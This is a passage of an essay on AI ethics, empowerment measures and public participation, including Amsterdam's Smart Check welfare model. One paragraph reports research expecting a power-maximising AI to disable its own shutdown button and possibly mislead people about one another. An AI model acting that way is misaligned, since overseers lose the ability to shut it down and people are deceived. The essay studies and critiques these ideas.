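Some critics of ethics washing conclude that ethics itself is the problem. Bietti traces this "ethics bashing" to several misunderstandings: that philosophy is a cover for bad behaviour, that it competes with political organising, and that it is ivory-tower talk about problems people should solve in practice. Bietti defends moral philosophy as a way to examine technology policy and compare the alternatives. A philosopher can question any practice, including setting up ethics boards.

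Bietti and Resseguier both distinguish ethics from what companies do in its name. But Resseguier thinks mainstream ethics is weak partly because it has neglected power, while Bietti mainly objects to how companies and their critics misuse and belittle philosophy. When the city has to choose between the 300 people and the 1,500 families, it needs Bietti's kind of inquiry and doesn't have it. However, even an excellent inquiry could produce nothing more than a report for an official. Resseguier's ethics would require that the claimants be able to do more afterwards than they could before.

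The political philosopher Raymond Geuss is much less friendly to moral philosophy. He opposes "ethics first" approaches, which work out ideal principles and then apply them to politics. He would begin by asking who does what to whom and for whose benefit, when the right moment to act is, and how people justify the existing arrangements. Anyone who asks these questions about the benefits office should probably also ask who else should take part in asking them. Geuss's question about timing fills a gap in Resseguier's approach. For example, the association is much more likely to get its search for unclaimed supplements in the months before the supplier's contract comes up for renewal than in the year after.

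Geuss also thinks that critics don't owe anyone a constructive proposal, since demanding one lets the existing system set the terms on which people may criticise it. Resseguier and Rodrigues willingly accept the demand and make recommendations to six groups. Some people who apply Geuss's ideas to data want to drop the word "ethics" and call their work politics, partly to make it less useful to companies for publicity. According to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), the scholars Lilly Irani and Ruha Benjamin have also distanced such work from the label "ethical AI". Calling the work politics does remind people that the city and the claimants have conflicting interests, and that more reflection may not resolve the conflict. But companies can learn to advertise their democratic values as they do their ethics, and the label doesn't change what claimants can do.

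The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff is closer to Resseguier. *The Ethics of AI* (Mühlhoff, 2025) advocates a "power-aware" ethics, which, like Resseguier's "attitude", is partly a matter of character. It requires people to learn to see structures. Mühlhoff gives an example of someone failing to see them, the claim that there is no gender pay gap, only individual women who each earn a competitive wage. In the closing chapter, *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff suggests asking who benefits from a technology, who gains power, who is heard and what business model drives it. The business model is easy to forget. If the city pays its supplier for each suspension, the supplier earns more by accusing more people, however ethical its staff are.

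Mühlhoff wants ethicists to begin with critique, finding out how a technology came to seem natural and whose interests that served, and only then to judge it and propose rules. An ethicist who skips the critique is likely to accept that the city needs a fraud score and suggest a fairer one.

Mühlhoff therefore disagrees sharply with Resseguier and Rodrigues, who want to give developers better tools and guidance fitted to their work. He thinks academics who measure bias or write guidelines are mostly doing the industry's work for it, often for free, and helping with its ethics washing. That seems too severe. The correction to Southside's cameras spared 80 people a day a mistaken stop, and those people are unlikely to have preferred that the engineers focus on critique.

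Mühlhoff's more important departure concerns "power to" itself. People enjoy search engines, translation programs and social media, which let them do things they couldn't do before. But using them also produces data for systems that control, exploit and discriminate against other people. Suppose a free app helps claimants fill in their benefit forms, and its maker sells the answers to a company that scores claimants for fraud. Each user saves an afternoon, but the answers improve a model that is used to suspend somebody else's benefits. An ethicist who counted only the users' gains would call the app empowering and miss this harm.

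For this reason Mühlhoff looks to collective political action, and to a state that regulates the industry, more than to individuals' abilities. Resseguier's ethics can accommodate this if it counts the effects on everyone, as the town's school leavers would also want. But Mühlhoff openly writes for sympathetic readers and does not try to win over sceptics by argument, such as a taxpayer who thinks the fraud score is fair. The claimants will have to find arguments that persuade him, because he votes for the same city council as they do.

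## Telling real empowerment from the promise of it

The largest AI companies already say they want to increase people's power to act. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), Microsoft states its mission as "to empower every person and every organization on the planet to achieve more". On the earnings call for the financial year ending June 2026, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said one goal was "ensuring AI empowers every person, amplifying their agency and ambition".

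Ethics washing requires a company to signal something its conduct doesn't match, and it is hard to think of conduct that wouldn't match this mission. The mission covers both people and the organizations that judge them, such as the forklift driver and the warehouse that rejects her, or the welfare claimant and the city that scores her. As a result, any product that somebody finds useful fulfils part of it.

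Meta has been more specific. In July 2025 its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that AI systems more capable than humans could begin "a new era of personal empowerment", with each person directing their own. In August 2026 he argued in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that if a few companies or governments hold the best AI, everyone else will be worse off, so the safest course is to give it to everyone and let people check one another's power. He promises free versions for billions of people and a private mode in which even Meta can't see what users tell their agents.

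This is a real argument, and parts of it are frank. Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta is "founder-controlled", says that nobody should decide alone how to release such systems, and gives the company's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models. But PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers, pointed out that the letter never mentions advertising, the source of nearly all Meta's revenue. Austin (2026), Meta's former vice-president of civil rights, grants in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* that the letter seems empowering "at first glance". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI, was blunter, describing Meta's path as one of "human replacement and disempowerment" (Fortune, 2026). Zuckerberg and Aguirre predict opposite results from the same products, and nobody can tell from the word "empowerment"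 which of them is right.

### How the word lost its politics

Something similar happened in development policy. In 1992 Srilatha Batliwala, an Indian feminist researcher and activist, began to investigate what South Asian organisations meant when they said they empowered women. In *Taking the power out of empowerment*, she recalls that everybody used the term and hardly anybody defined it. After a year of discussion with more than 25 organisations, she published a definition of empowerment as a process that transforms relations of power between people and between social groups. Giving women credit or land titles was not enough, because the process had to challenge the ideas that justify inequality, such as caste; change who controls money, natural resources and knowledge; and transform institutions such as the family, the state and the market.

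In the programmes she had in mind, poor women met in local collectives, worked out what kept them poor and decided what to change. Women's groups campaigned against dowry violence and for reform of the rape law. Some programmes also lent money, and women spent the extra income on better food, health care and schooling for their children.

Batliwala thinks these early successes contributed to what went wrong. Governments and donors wanted quick results and kept the parts that were easiest to manage. In India, "women's empowerment" shrank to self-help groups that did little except save and lend, and to reserved seats for women in local government. Batliwala finds little evidence that either produced lasting changes in women's position, and cites research finding that such schemes could leave women with more debt and two or three times as much work.

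The word "empowerment" also came to describe individuals instead of groups. Batliwala saw a billboard in Bangalore advertising jobs at an IT company with the words "Empower yourself". She contrasts this with the Dalit women she had worked with, members of castes that others treated as untouchable, who fought for the right to burn their dead in the upper-caste cremation ground. The agents that Zuckerberg promises would also serve individuals, each working on one person's goals.

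Cornwall (2014), in *Reclaiming feminist visions of empowerment*, criticises the "glib and glossy" versions of empowerment that corporations and aid agencies promote. Cornwall (2016), in *Women's empowerment*, adds that agencies mostly ask what women can do for development, and that they roll out standard programmes like motorways across any terrain, hiding the routes women were already taking, alone or together.

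Batliwala championed the older approach and helped to design one of its programmes, so she isn't a neutral witness. A woman whose loan lets her pay a doctor has gained power to act, even if caste relations in her village stay the same. In Batliwala's history, some donors dropped the collectives because their results were slow and hard to count, so demanding figures as proof of empowerment can drive out the kind that brings the most change. She ends the chapter by calling for a new language, but in *Putting power back into empowerment* she decides that the old word is worth reclaiming.

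### Appeals to vulnerable users

Defenders of AI often point to the people with the greatest needs. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, the linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney (2026) object to this argument. They describe people who recognise the harms of AI but want to keep room for "responsible" use, and who argue that it will bring health advice or education to those who lack them. Bender and Muldowney accept that the needs are real, but a real need doesn't prove that a product meets it, or that the product is worth the harm it does to everyone else. They cite "disability dongles", a critical name for gadgets offered as solutions to barriers that disabled people face.

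They recommend asking what need a person wants to meet and how else they could meet it. They also want people to stop treating "AI" as one thing. Software that turns images of printed pages into text was useful long before chatbots, so its usefulness is no argument for chatbots.

Critics are right that people's need for help doesn't prove that a product empowers them. A city that replaces its benefits advisers with a chatbot can't justify this by pointing to claimants' need for advice, because the advisers met the same need. The best reply comes from people who have used such a product and found it better than what they had. In 2023 Jonathan Mosen, a blind man in New Zealand, told The New York Times about an early version of the Be My Eyes app that used OpenAI's software to describe photographs. In a hotel bathroom, it told him which dispenser held the shampoo, so he didn't have to ask a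 member of staff.

Then the app stopped describing people's faces, and Mosen objected that he should have the same information as a sighted person. OpenAI had a reason for the change, because people in photographs may not want strangers' software to identify them. Still, the company decided how much of his new ability he would keep. It is consistent to say that the app increased Mosen's power to act and also gave OpenAI some power over him, although Bender and Muldowney call the middle ground on AI "untenable".

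### From a tool to an ability

Mosen could find out in a minute whether the app worked for him. A claim about millions of people is harder to check, and the capability approach explains why counting users isn't enough. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes a resource, such as a bicycle, from "functionings", the things a person actually does or is, such as getting to work or being well fed. A person's "capability" is the range of functionings she could choose. A bicycle adds to it only if she can ride, the roads are passable, and the people around her allow women to cycle. Writers on the approach call these personal, environmental and social "conversion factors", because they determine how far she can turn the resource into functionings.

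Suppose the city gives 1,000 claimants a free AI agent that drafts appeals. Only 700 have a phone that can run it, and only 500 of those read well enough to check what it writes. The benefits office is short of staff, so it answers just 300 of the 500 before their rent is due. The agent's maker can truthfully say that it reached 1,000 people, but only 300 gained the ability to appeal in time. More caseworkers or help with reading would raise that number, but a more capable agent might not.

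Usage figures can mislead too. Sen points out that a fasting person and a starving person may eat equally little, but only the fasting person could choose to eat. A claimant who never opens the agent may prefer to phone a caseworker. If the city closes its phone line, use of the agent will rise because claimants have lost an option.

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum disagree about which abilities to check. Nussbaum argues that a just society must bring everyone up to a minimum level of each of the ten capabilities on her list. Sen refuses to endorse a fixed list because he thinks people should settle their priorities in public discussion. Nussbaum's list makes it harder for a company to pass off a trivial choice as empowerment, but claimants had no part in writing it. Under Sen's approach, claimants could say that three weeks without money matter more to them than a better agent, but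 an auditor would have to wait for them to say so.

### Counting options in bits

Some computer scientists have tried to measure what an agent can do without any list of what is worth doing. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed such a measure in 2005 for animals and robots. They noticed that sugar is good for a bacterium and money is good for a person for the same reason: both give their owner more options. They defined empowerment as the most information that an agent's actions could carry into what it later senses. Let *A* be the action and *S* the resulting state:

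E = the maximum, over all ways of choosing *A*, of I(*A*; *S*)

I(*A*; *S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* given *A*)

H is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. I(*A*; *S*), the "mutual information", is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. Because it takes the maximum, the measure describes what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. This "empowerment" is therefore the level of "power to" that an agent has, rather than a gain in it.

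Suppose a claimant whose payments have stopped can ask for a review, an emergency loan, a different benefit or a place on a training course, and each request reliably gets her what she asked for. If she chooses at random, an observer faces four equally likely results, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing her choice removes all of it, so she has 2 − 0 = 2 bits of empowerment. If all four requests end in the same refusal, there is no uncertainty to remove, and she has 0 bits. If one request gets her money and the other three get the refusal, she can bring about two different results, and has 1 bit. If a clerk picks one of the four results at random whatever she asks for, the results vary, but she has 0 bits because her choice doesn't affect them.

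The agent must also be able to perceive the effect. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as a measure of both control and the ability to sense it. If a claimant's complaint leads the city to change a rule, but the claimant never hears about the change, it does not count toward the claimant's empowerment.

The measure is precise, but it doesn't account for whether the results are worth having. If the city sends one of four differently worded refusals depending on which form the claimant fills in, she has 2 bits again. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged this with the example of an animal that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash of light. The flash counts towards its empowerment whether or not it is "useful". The measure also leaves out harm to others. An official who can stop or continue the payments of four claimants has 16 possible combinations, or 4 bits, and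 the harm to the claimants doesn't lower that score.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how far this can go wrong. They imagine a person with four possible goals and three moves, and an AI assistant that can offer her either of two interfaces. One is a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. At each move she can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other interface lets her attain whichever goal she has. She can reach one of the four goals at one of the three moves, or reach none, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment in the 2005 sense would therefore give her the switches.

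They also examine an interface with two outputs. It normally gives each user what she wants 90% of the time, but after the outputs are swapped, it never does. Yet an observer who knew the wiring could learn exactly as much from either version about what the user had wanted. Zuckerberg's 2025 text promises a system that "knows us deeply", and a company could keep that promise perfectly without its users getting what they want.

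Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use a deployed system's records to compare how often people get what they want with how often they would get it by chance. If each of the city's cases ended in one of the claimant's four results, 25% of claimants would get what they wanted by chance. If 90% did, the formula would guarantee that the results carried at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits of information about what claimants wanted. The auditor would still need to look at the 90% itself, because a system that thwarted everybody would also score above zero. The result also depends on which goals are listed, so a claimant who wanted the city to stop scoring people would not appear in the figures unless that goal was on the list.

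### Adding up power fairly

A measure for one person can't settle whether a gain came at somebody else's expense. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed an objective for an AI system that serves many people. For each person, they square the probability of attaining each possible goal, so that reliable options count for more, and add up the results. A person who can choose between two certain results scores 1² + 1² = 2, and one who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, scores 4 × (½)² = 1. The base-2 logarithm of the score gives each person's power in bits, which is 1 for the first person and 0 for the second. Heitzig and Potham name Sen's approach as the inspiration in a later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026).

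The 2025 version combines people's scores by adding up 1 divided by each score, and the AI tries to keep the total low. Suppose a claimant and an official each have two certain options, so the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If the AI takes one option from the claimant and gives the official a million, the total rises to just over 1, so the AI won't make that trade. An AI that added up bits would make it, because the sum would rise from 2 to about 20. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule, no gain to the official can make up for leaving the claimant with only one option.

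The protection weakens as more people gain. With two officials, the total starts at 1.5. If the claimant drops to one option and each official rises to five, it falls to 1 + ⅕ + ⅕ = 1.4, and the AI goes ahead. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove how strong the penalty must be to prevent this. With a penalty of strength ξ, which was 1 in the example, a person's last choice is safe against gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who also start with two options. To protect one claimant against gains to 10,000 others, ξ would have to be above 13. But an AI with such a strong penalty would refuse to help 10,000 people if one person would lose her last choice, even a minor one. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

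Their objective also doesn't reward an AI for giving people too many options, because someone who makes mistakes is less likely to get what she wants when she has to choose from a very long list. In a simulation with a locked door, a robot learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. It was given only the information that a person might want to reach any open square. But there was only one simulated person, so the experiment didn't test the penalty for inequality.

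The side effects are less attractive. Heitzig and Potham expect that such an AI would usually disable a button that could destroy it, since it couldn't help anybody once destroyed. They also expect that it might mislead people about one another if this helped people reach more goals. They have not yet studied people's ability to influence what others can attain, which is a large part of "power over". The claimant's low score would show that something was wrong, but not that the official was responsible.

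### Five questions for a promise to empower

These measures need a complete model of what everyone could do, which nobody has for a city, let alone for Meta's users. But the problems they bring out, together with Sen's bicycle and Batliwala's history, suggest some questions for anyone who claims to empower people:

1. What can particular people do now that they couldn't do before, and do they think it matters?
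2. Does this include those with the least money, time, health and education?
3. Will they still be better off when their rivals and opponents have the same tool? If not, they have gained a resource but no power.
4. Who can do less as a result, and has the provider gained control over anyone?
5. Can the provider withdraw or change the tool without its users' consent?

Zuckerberg's letter contains a good case to try them on. He imagines that everyone has a superintelligent lawyer, and concludes that courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford a better lawyer. A welfare claimant who has never had a lawyer could gain a lot from this, and she could use a free version if she had a phone and was able to follow its advice.

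The third question is harder for Zuckerberg to answer. The company that scores claimants would have a superintelligent lawyer too, and Meta plans to auction extra computing power to customers who want more than the free version provides. Elsewhere in the letter, Zuckerberg expects the police and armed forces to stay ahead of criminals because more computing power will get them more intelligence "from the same models". By the same reasoning, the scoring company could buy more computing power than the claimant and have the stronger lawyer. Her position might still improve, since a weaker lawyer is better than none. But if the company used its lawyer to contest every appeal, she could face a longer dispute and still go three weeks without money.

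On the last question, the letter gives Meta's directors a say in the safety of new models, but gives the claimant no say in whether the free version continues or what it will do for her. If Meta decided that its free agents should no longer handle benefit appeals, she could complain or look for another supplier, like Mosen when the app stopped describing faces.

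## Taking part in decisions about AI

Claimants who rely on Meta's agents can object to a change only after the company has made it. An obvious remedy is to include the people an AI system affects in decisions about it. Researchers, companies and governments all recommend this, but they use "participation" to mean anything from a two-hour workshop to a veto.

### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein had been the American housing department's chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a 1960s programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods. She thought most of what cities called participation was an empty ritual. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she defined real participation as redistributing power to people excluded from politics and the economy, and ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens had over the result.

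| Rung | What citizens can do |
|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Run a programme or institution themselves |
| 7. Delegated power | Outvote officials on a particular plan, or veto it |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate under rules that officials can't change alone |
| 5. Placation | Give advice, which officials may reject |
| 4. Consultation | Express opinions in surveys and hearings |
| 3. Informing | Hear what officials have planned |
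| 2. Therapy | Receive treatment for their supposed failings |
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to a plan officials have already made |

Arnstein calls manipulation and therapy "non-participation". Her example of therapy is a father in Pennsylvania whose baby died after a hospital doctor told him to take it home and feed it sugar water. He complained to the local anti-poverty agency, and its board invited him to childcare classes. She calls informing, consultation and placation "tokenism", because citizens can speak but can't make anyone act on what they say. In New Haven, officials asked a large and angry crowd to raise their hands if they wanted a health clinic, and called this participation in planning.

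Citizens have real power only at the level of partnership or above. In Philadelphia, officials showed community leaders a finished application for Model Cities money, more than 400 pages long. The leaders threatened a protest, so the city gave residents time to review the application, and they rewrote the section on their own role. Their organisation got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organisers. The city also had to settle any disagreement with the organisation before sending a plan to the city council. About 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, in all but one case because angry residents had demanded it.

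Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and neither the powerful nor the powerless agree among themselves. The ladder also leaves out how much a decision matters. Residents could have complete control over where to put six playgrounds while officials decided whether to demolish the neighbourhood. A fair grade has to reflect both what people were allowed to decide and how much power they had over it.

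### Work, consultation and justice

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns AI researchers against participation washing, or consulting people for show. It distinguishes three things that people call participation. In participation as work, people help to build or improve AI systems, often without knowing it, as when they pick out traffic lights in photographs to prove they are human. In participation as consultation, designers ask people for their views during a short project. In participation as justice, designers and communities work together for years and both benefit. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) likens this scale to Arnstein's ladder, and adds that in participation as justice the community helps decide whether to build a model at all.

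Sloane and colleagues also give an economic reason why consultation tends to be thin. A software company makes money by selling the same product in many places at little extra cost, but consulting people properly costs about as much in each new city as in the first. The supplier of the town's hiring software might hold excellent workshops there and then sell the software in towns where it consulted nobody. Sloane and colleagues go further, saying that under capitalism it "appears impossible" to design AI products that are truly just. Their short paper doesn't establish such a general claim, and by recommending steps such as asking users for consent and paying them, they assume that companies can at least do better.

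In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) are more hopeful. Their best example is Masakhane, an online community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries who work on translation software for African languages that the industry had neglected. Anyone could join, whatever their training. Members voted on public agendas, collected the language data and judged the translations. They produced 46 benchmarks, including ones for translating English into 39 African languages. This is close to citizen control of the project. But Birhane and colleagues point out that a company with more computers could use the community's data to make its own products and give the speakers nothing.

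They also describe a much older abuse from the 1920s, when British officials in tropical Africa governed through local chiefs. This let the officials present colonial rule as participation while the chiefs enforced colonial orders. Six of the seven researchers worked at Google or DeepMind, and Birhane was an intern at DeepMind, so their warnings about companies taking over participation can't be dismissed as outsiders' prejudice.

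### What participants were allowed to decide

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined how much say participants had in AI projects. They analysed 80 research articles on AI systems designed with participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the articles' authors.

All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, such as how the system explained its results. Only eight let them help shape the system's scope and purpose, and eight asked for their views on the model, such as which facts it should consider or what score should trigger action. None let them rule out AI. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Sixty-eight projects used methods such as surveys, interviews and role play, and 57 of those consulted participants only once.

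The way the sample was chosen weakens the finding that nobody could rule out AI. Delgado and colleagues included only articles that described the design of an AI system, so they probably would have missed any project that researchers dropped because a community persuaded them to. The interviews are better evidence. Researchers in companies, universities and government said that they could often discuss how to use AI with participants but not whether to use it, because their organisations had already decided that. The sample also leaves out companies that never consult anybody, so practice across the industry is probably worse than in the sample.

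One interviewee said that "participatory" in practice often meant two hours, and argued that this was better than nothing. Two hours might get the forklift driver a clearer rejection letter, which has some value. But the supplier could then advertise that it had designed the software with job seekers, which would make it harder for the driver to convince anyone that the deduction for carers was unfair.

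### Amsterdam's fair fraud model

Amsterdam tried to build something close to the imagined city's welfare score. In 2019 it began work on Smart Check, a model to decide which applications for welfare benefits its investigators should examine. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), investigators could demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applicants found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year. It had good reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

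The city followed almost every recommendation in the guidelines. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and limited it to 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of the effects on privacy and human rights. One employee had to check each flagged application, another investigated it and a third made the final decision. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte both approved the project.

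The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised Amsterdam on welfare. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021, explained the data and the tests for bias, and answered questions. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected that treating an applicant's age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, that the city was processing too much personal data to catch a few irregularities, and that there was too little democratic control. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables and continued with the project.

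Two months later, staff tested the first model on recent applications. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city's caseworkers had the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals. Staff then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases in training, and in tests the gap between nationalities almost disappeared.

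Amsterdam tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results, using figures the city calculated at the journalists' request. The bias had reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer.

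The city's platform gives a more favorable account, in which the model seemed to do better than the old method and the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports explains that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. Any claim about which was better is therefore uncertain. In both accounts, the city couldn't show that the model did not discriminate, which was the point that mattered politically.

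Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive member responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Staff had wanted perhaps another year to improve it. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had advised the city that month to give up. In April 2024, the elected city council agreed to end the project.

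This was placation on Arnstein's ladder, because benefit recipients could advise but officials decided which parts of the advice to accept. The platform credits participation with a "crucial role", which is fair for the choice of variables. But the project continued for 20 months after the Participation Council had asked the city to stop, and it ended because the model was biased. The objection that scoring every applicant was disproportionate would have applied equally to an unbiased model, but it was never the basis for a decision. The elected councillors were initially even lower on the ladder. They learned of the pilot in the month it was due to start, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, complained that the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote.

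Ending the project didn't make the system fair either, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, replied that recipients had always said the old system discriminated. She and other advocates had wanted the city to deal with the cost of living and the burden on recipients of reporting every change in their circumstances. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. The city spent roughly €500,000 on Smart Check, and recipients never had a chance to choose what to build with the money.

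In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. The official notice, Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), cites an evaluation that found the Participation Council wasn't working properly, and does not link the decision to Smart Check. A replacement body was set up in 2025. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city's executive appoints its six to twelve members, who can advise on any welfare policy, whether or not they are asked. The executive must expressly consider their advice if it arrives on time. Former members of the old council can't join, which gives other people a turn but excludes those who remember Smart Check.

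### Asking the public how a model should behave

AI companies have consulted far more people about the principles their models follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the most widely accepted proposals into a "constitution", a list of principles for a model to follow, and trained an experimental model on it. Participants could introduce ideas that the company had not thought of. But Anthropic decided what to do with the results, and it continued to use its own constitution for its commercial models. The following year it added one principle from the exercise, on respecting the rights of disabled people.

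OpenAI did something similar for its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In earlier pilot studies, it had asked about 1,000 people to review its models' behaviour and proposed rules. For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. The company wrote that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, but it chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to adopt.

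This is consultation, one rung below what Amsterdam offered. The Participation Council met the city's staff several times, could raise its own subjects, and told the city to abandon the project. A survey participant could say how a model should answer a question, but the survey gave her no way to stop a model's release or make sure OpenAI acted on her answer. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that such exercises help "keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and shape its behaviour. That is a large claim, because the company is free to ignore the survey's results.

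Surveys are also a poor way to discover what people would want if they knew their options. Arnstein describes poor mothers who said in one survey after another that they wanted playgrounds. They assumed they might get something small, and nobody had told them that free health insurance was a possibility. Similarly, if a company asks people about a chatbot's manners, their answers will be about manners rather than other changes they might want if they knew those were possible.

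OpenAI's exercise reached people in many countries and changed the document for a product that a very large number of people use, whereas Amsterdam consulted 15 people in one city. A broad survey may be more useful than a small council for a question such as how a chatbot should discuss religion. The Amsterdam approach suits a system that can cut off someone's income, because such a system affects a definite group of people who have a great deal to lose.

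### Four objections

Participation takes time that poor people can't easily spare. One woman told Arnstein's contemporaries that nothing ever came of their surveys, except that the interviewer earned $3 an hour and her own washing didn't get done. Some residents in Model Cities went to three to five meetings a week. Philadelphia paid its citizen leaders $7 a meeting. Paying participants is fair, but it can also buy their silence. Arnstein reports that some mayors privately boasted of hiring militant Black leaders to muzzle them. Payment is safer when it comes from a community organisation that controls its own budget, as Philadelphia's did, than when officials can withdraw it from a troublesome member.

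The people who take part in a decision may not speak for anyone else. The housing department found that most Model Cities worked with residents who were more upwardly mobile than their neighbours, and Birhane and colleagues note that invitations usually don't reach the worst off. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients and at most 15 council members. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council was too emotional ever to approve Smart Check, but some evidence suggests that its distrust was widely shared. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which benefit recipients fundamentally rejected AI in welfare decisions, and a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly. The study doesn't show what Amsterdam's recipients thought, but the city could have asked them.

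Voting can also leave a small group worse off. If the residents of the city with face recognition cameras voted on them, everyone outside Southside could vote for cameras they would never walk past. The exercise by Anthropic and its partner partly addressed this problem with software that sorted participants into groups with similar opinions and scored each proposal by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. A proposal that 90% of one group and 20% of the other accepted would score 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while one that 60% of each accepted would score 0.36. This protects a minority that votes differently from others across many questions, but does little for wheelchair users who are scattered across both groups and agree with each other only about wheelchairs. They would need seats of their own, or a veto over the decisions that affect them most.

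Some questions need expertise. The Participation Council couldn't have discovered that the model's bias had reversed, because finding this out took data scientists and months of records. But experts make mistakes about people's lives. In Denver, planners thought poor residents needed lessons in how to shop, because local stores overcharged them. The residents explained that the same stores gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The planners then dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions.

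Some questions that look technical are about values. Smart Check's first model wrongly flagged about 18% of all non-Dutch applicants and 14% of Dutch ones, which looks like bias against foreigners. Yet among the applicants it flagged, about 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch were flagged wrongly, which looks like bias against the Dutch. As with the bank that had to choose a measure of fairness, correcting one gap tends to widen the other. The city chose to equalise the first measure, the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation does harm. Someone who has been through an investigation is at least as qualified to make that choice as a statistician who can explain it.

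### Conditions for a real say

The evidence for what works comes from case studies, surveys of published projects and the experience of people like Arnstein, not from experiments comparing methods. It is stronger for some conditions than for others.

There is a strong case for involving citizens early. Amsterdam had worked on Smart Check for about two years before it consulted the Participation Council, and by then most of the remaining questions were about which variables to use. Because staff explained the model in detail, council members with no technical training could pick out age as a problem. In Providence, by contrast, residents asked why the white half of a neighbourhood should get four playgrounds and the Black half two. An official answered with a lecture on costs per square foot, and the residents gave in. Arnstein's remedy was to let citizens hire and fire their own experts.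 Amsterdam's new council gets help from city staff, who will write up its advice according to its wishes. This saves members a lot of work but leaves them dependent on the people they are advising.

There is less direct evidence for paying participants. Nobody has shown that Philadelphia's residents won more because they received $7 a meeting. The argument for pay is mainly that it is fair, and that unpaid meetings are likely to attract people who can afford to attend.

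A right to say no matters most where people object to a system's purpose. The Participation Council's main complaint was of this kind, and better information and an earlier invitation would not have answered it. But giving 15 appointed people a permanent veto over how an elected government spends public money is hard to justify. Birhane and colleagues insist that participation can't replace democratic decisions, especially about enforcing the law. A narrower right would avoid most of this difficulty. The Participation Council could have been allowed to block the pilot until the elected city council had debated its objections and voted. Amsterdam would then have had that debate in 2022, before it scored any real applicants.

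An AI company has no elected council to settle such a dispute, so its users would need some other way to make a refusal effective. Even in a city, residents can lose a right to refuse if the body that holds it is abolished. Amsterdam's councillors could abolish the Participation Council with a single vote. Philadelphia's residents could threaten a protest because they had an organisation that the city hadn't created.

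## Ownership, refusal and collective bargaining

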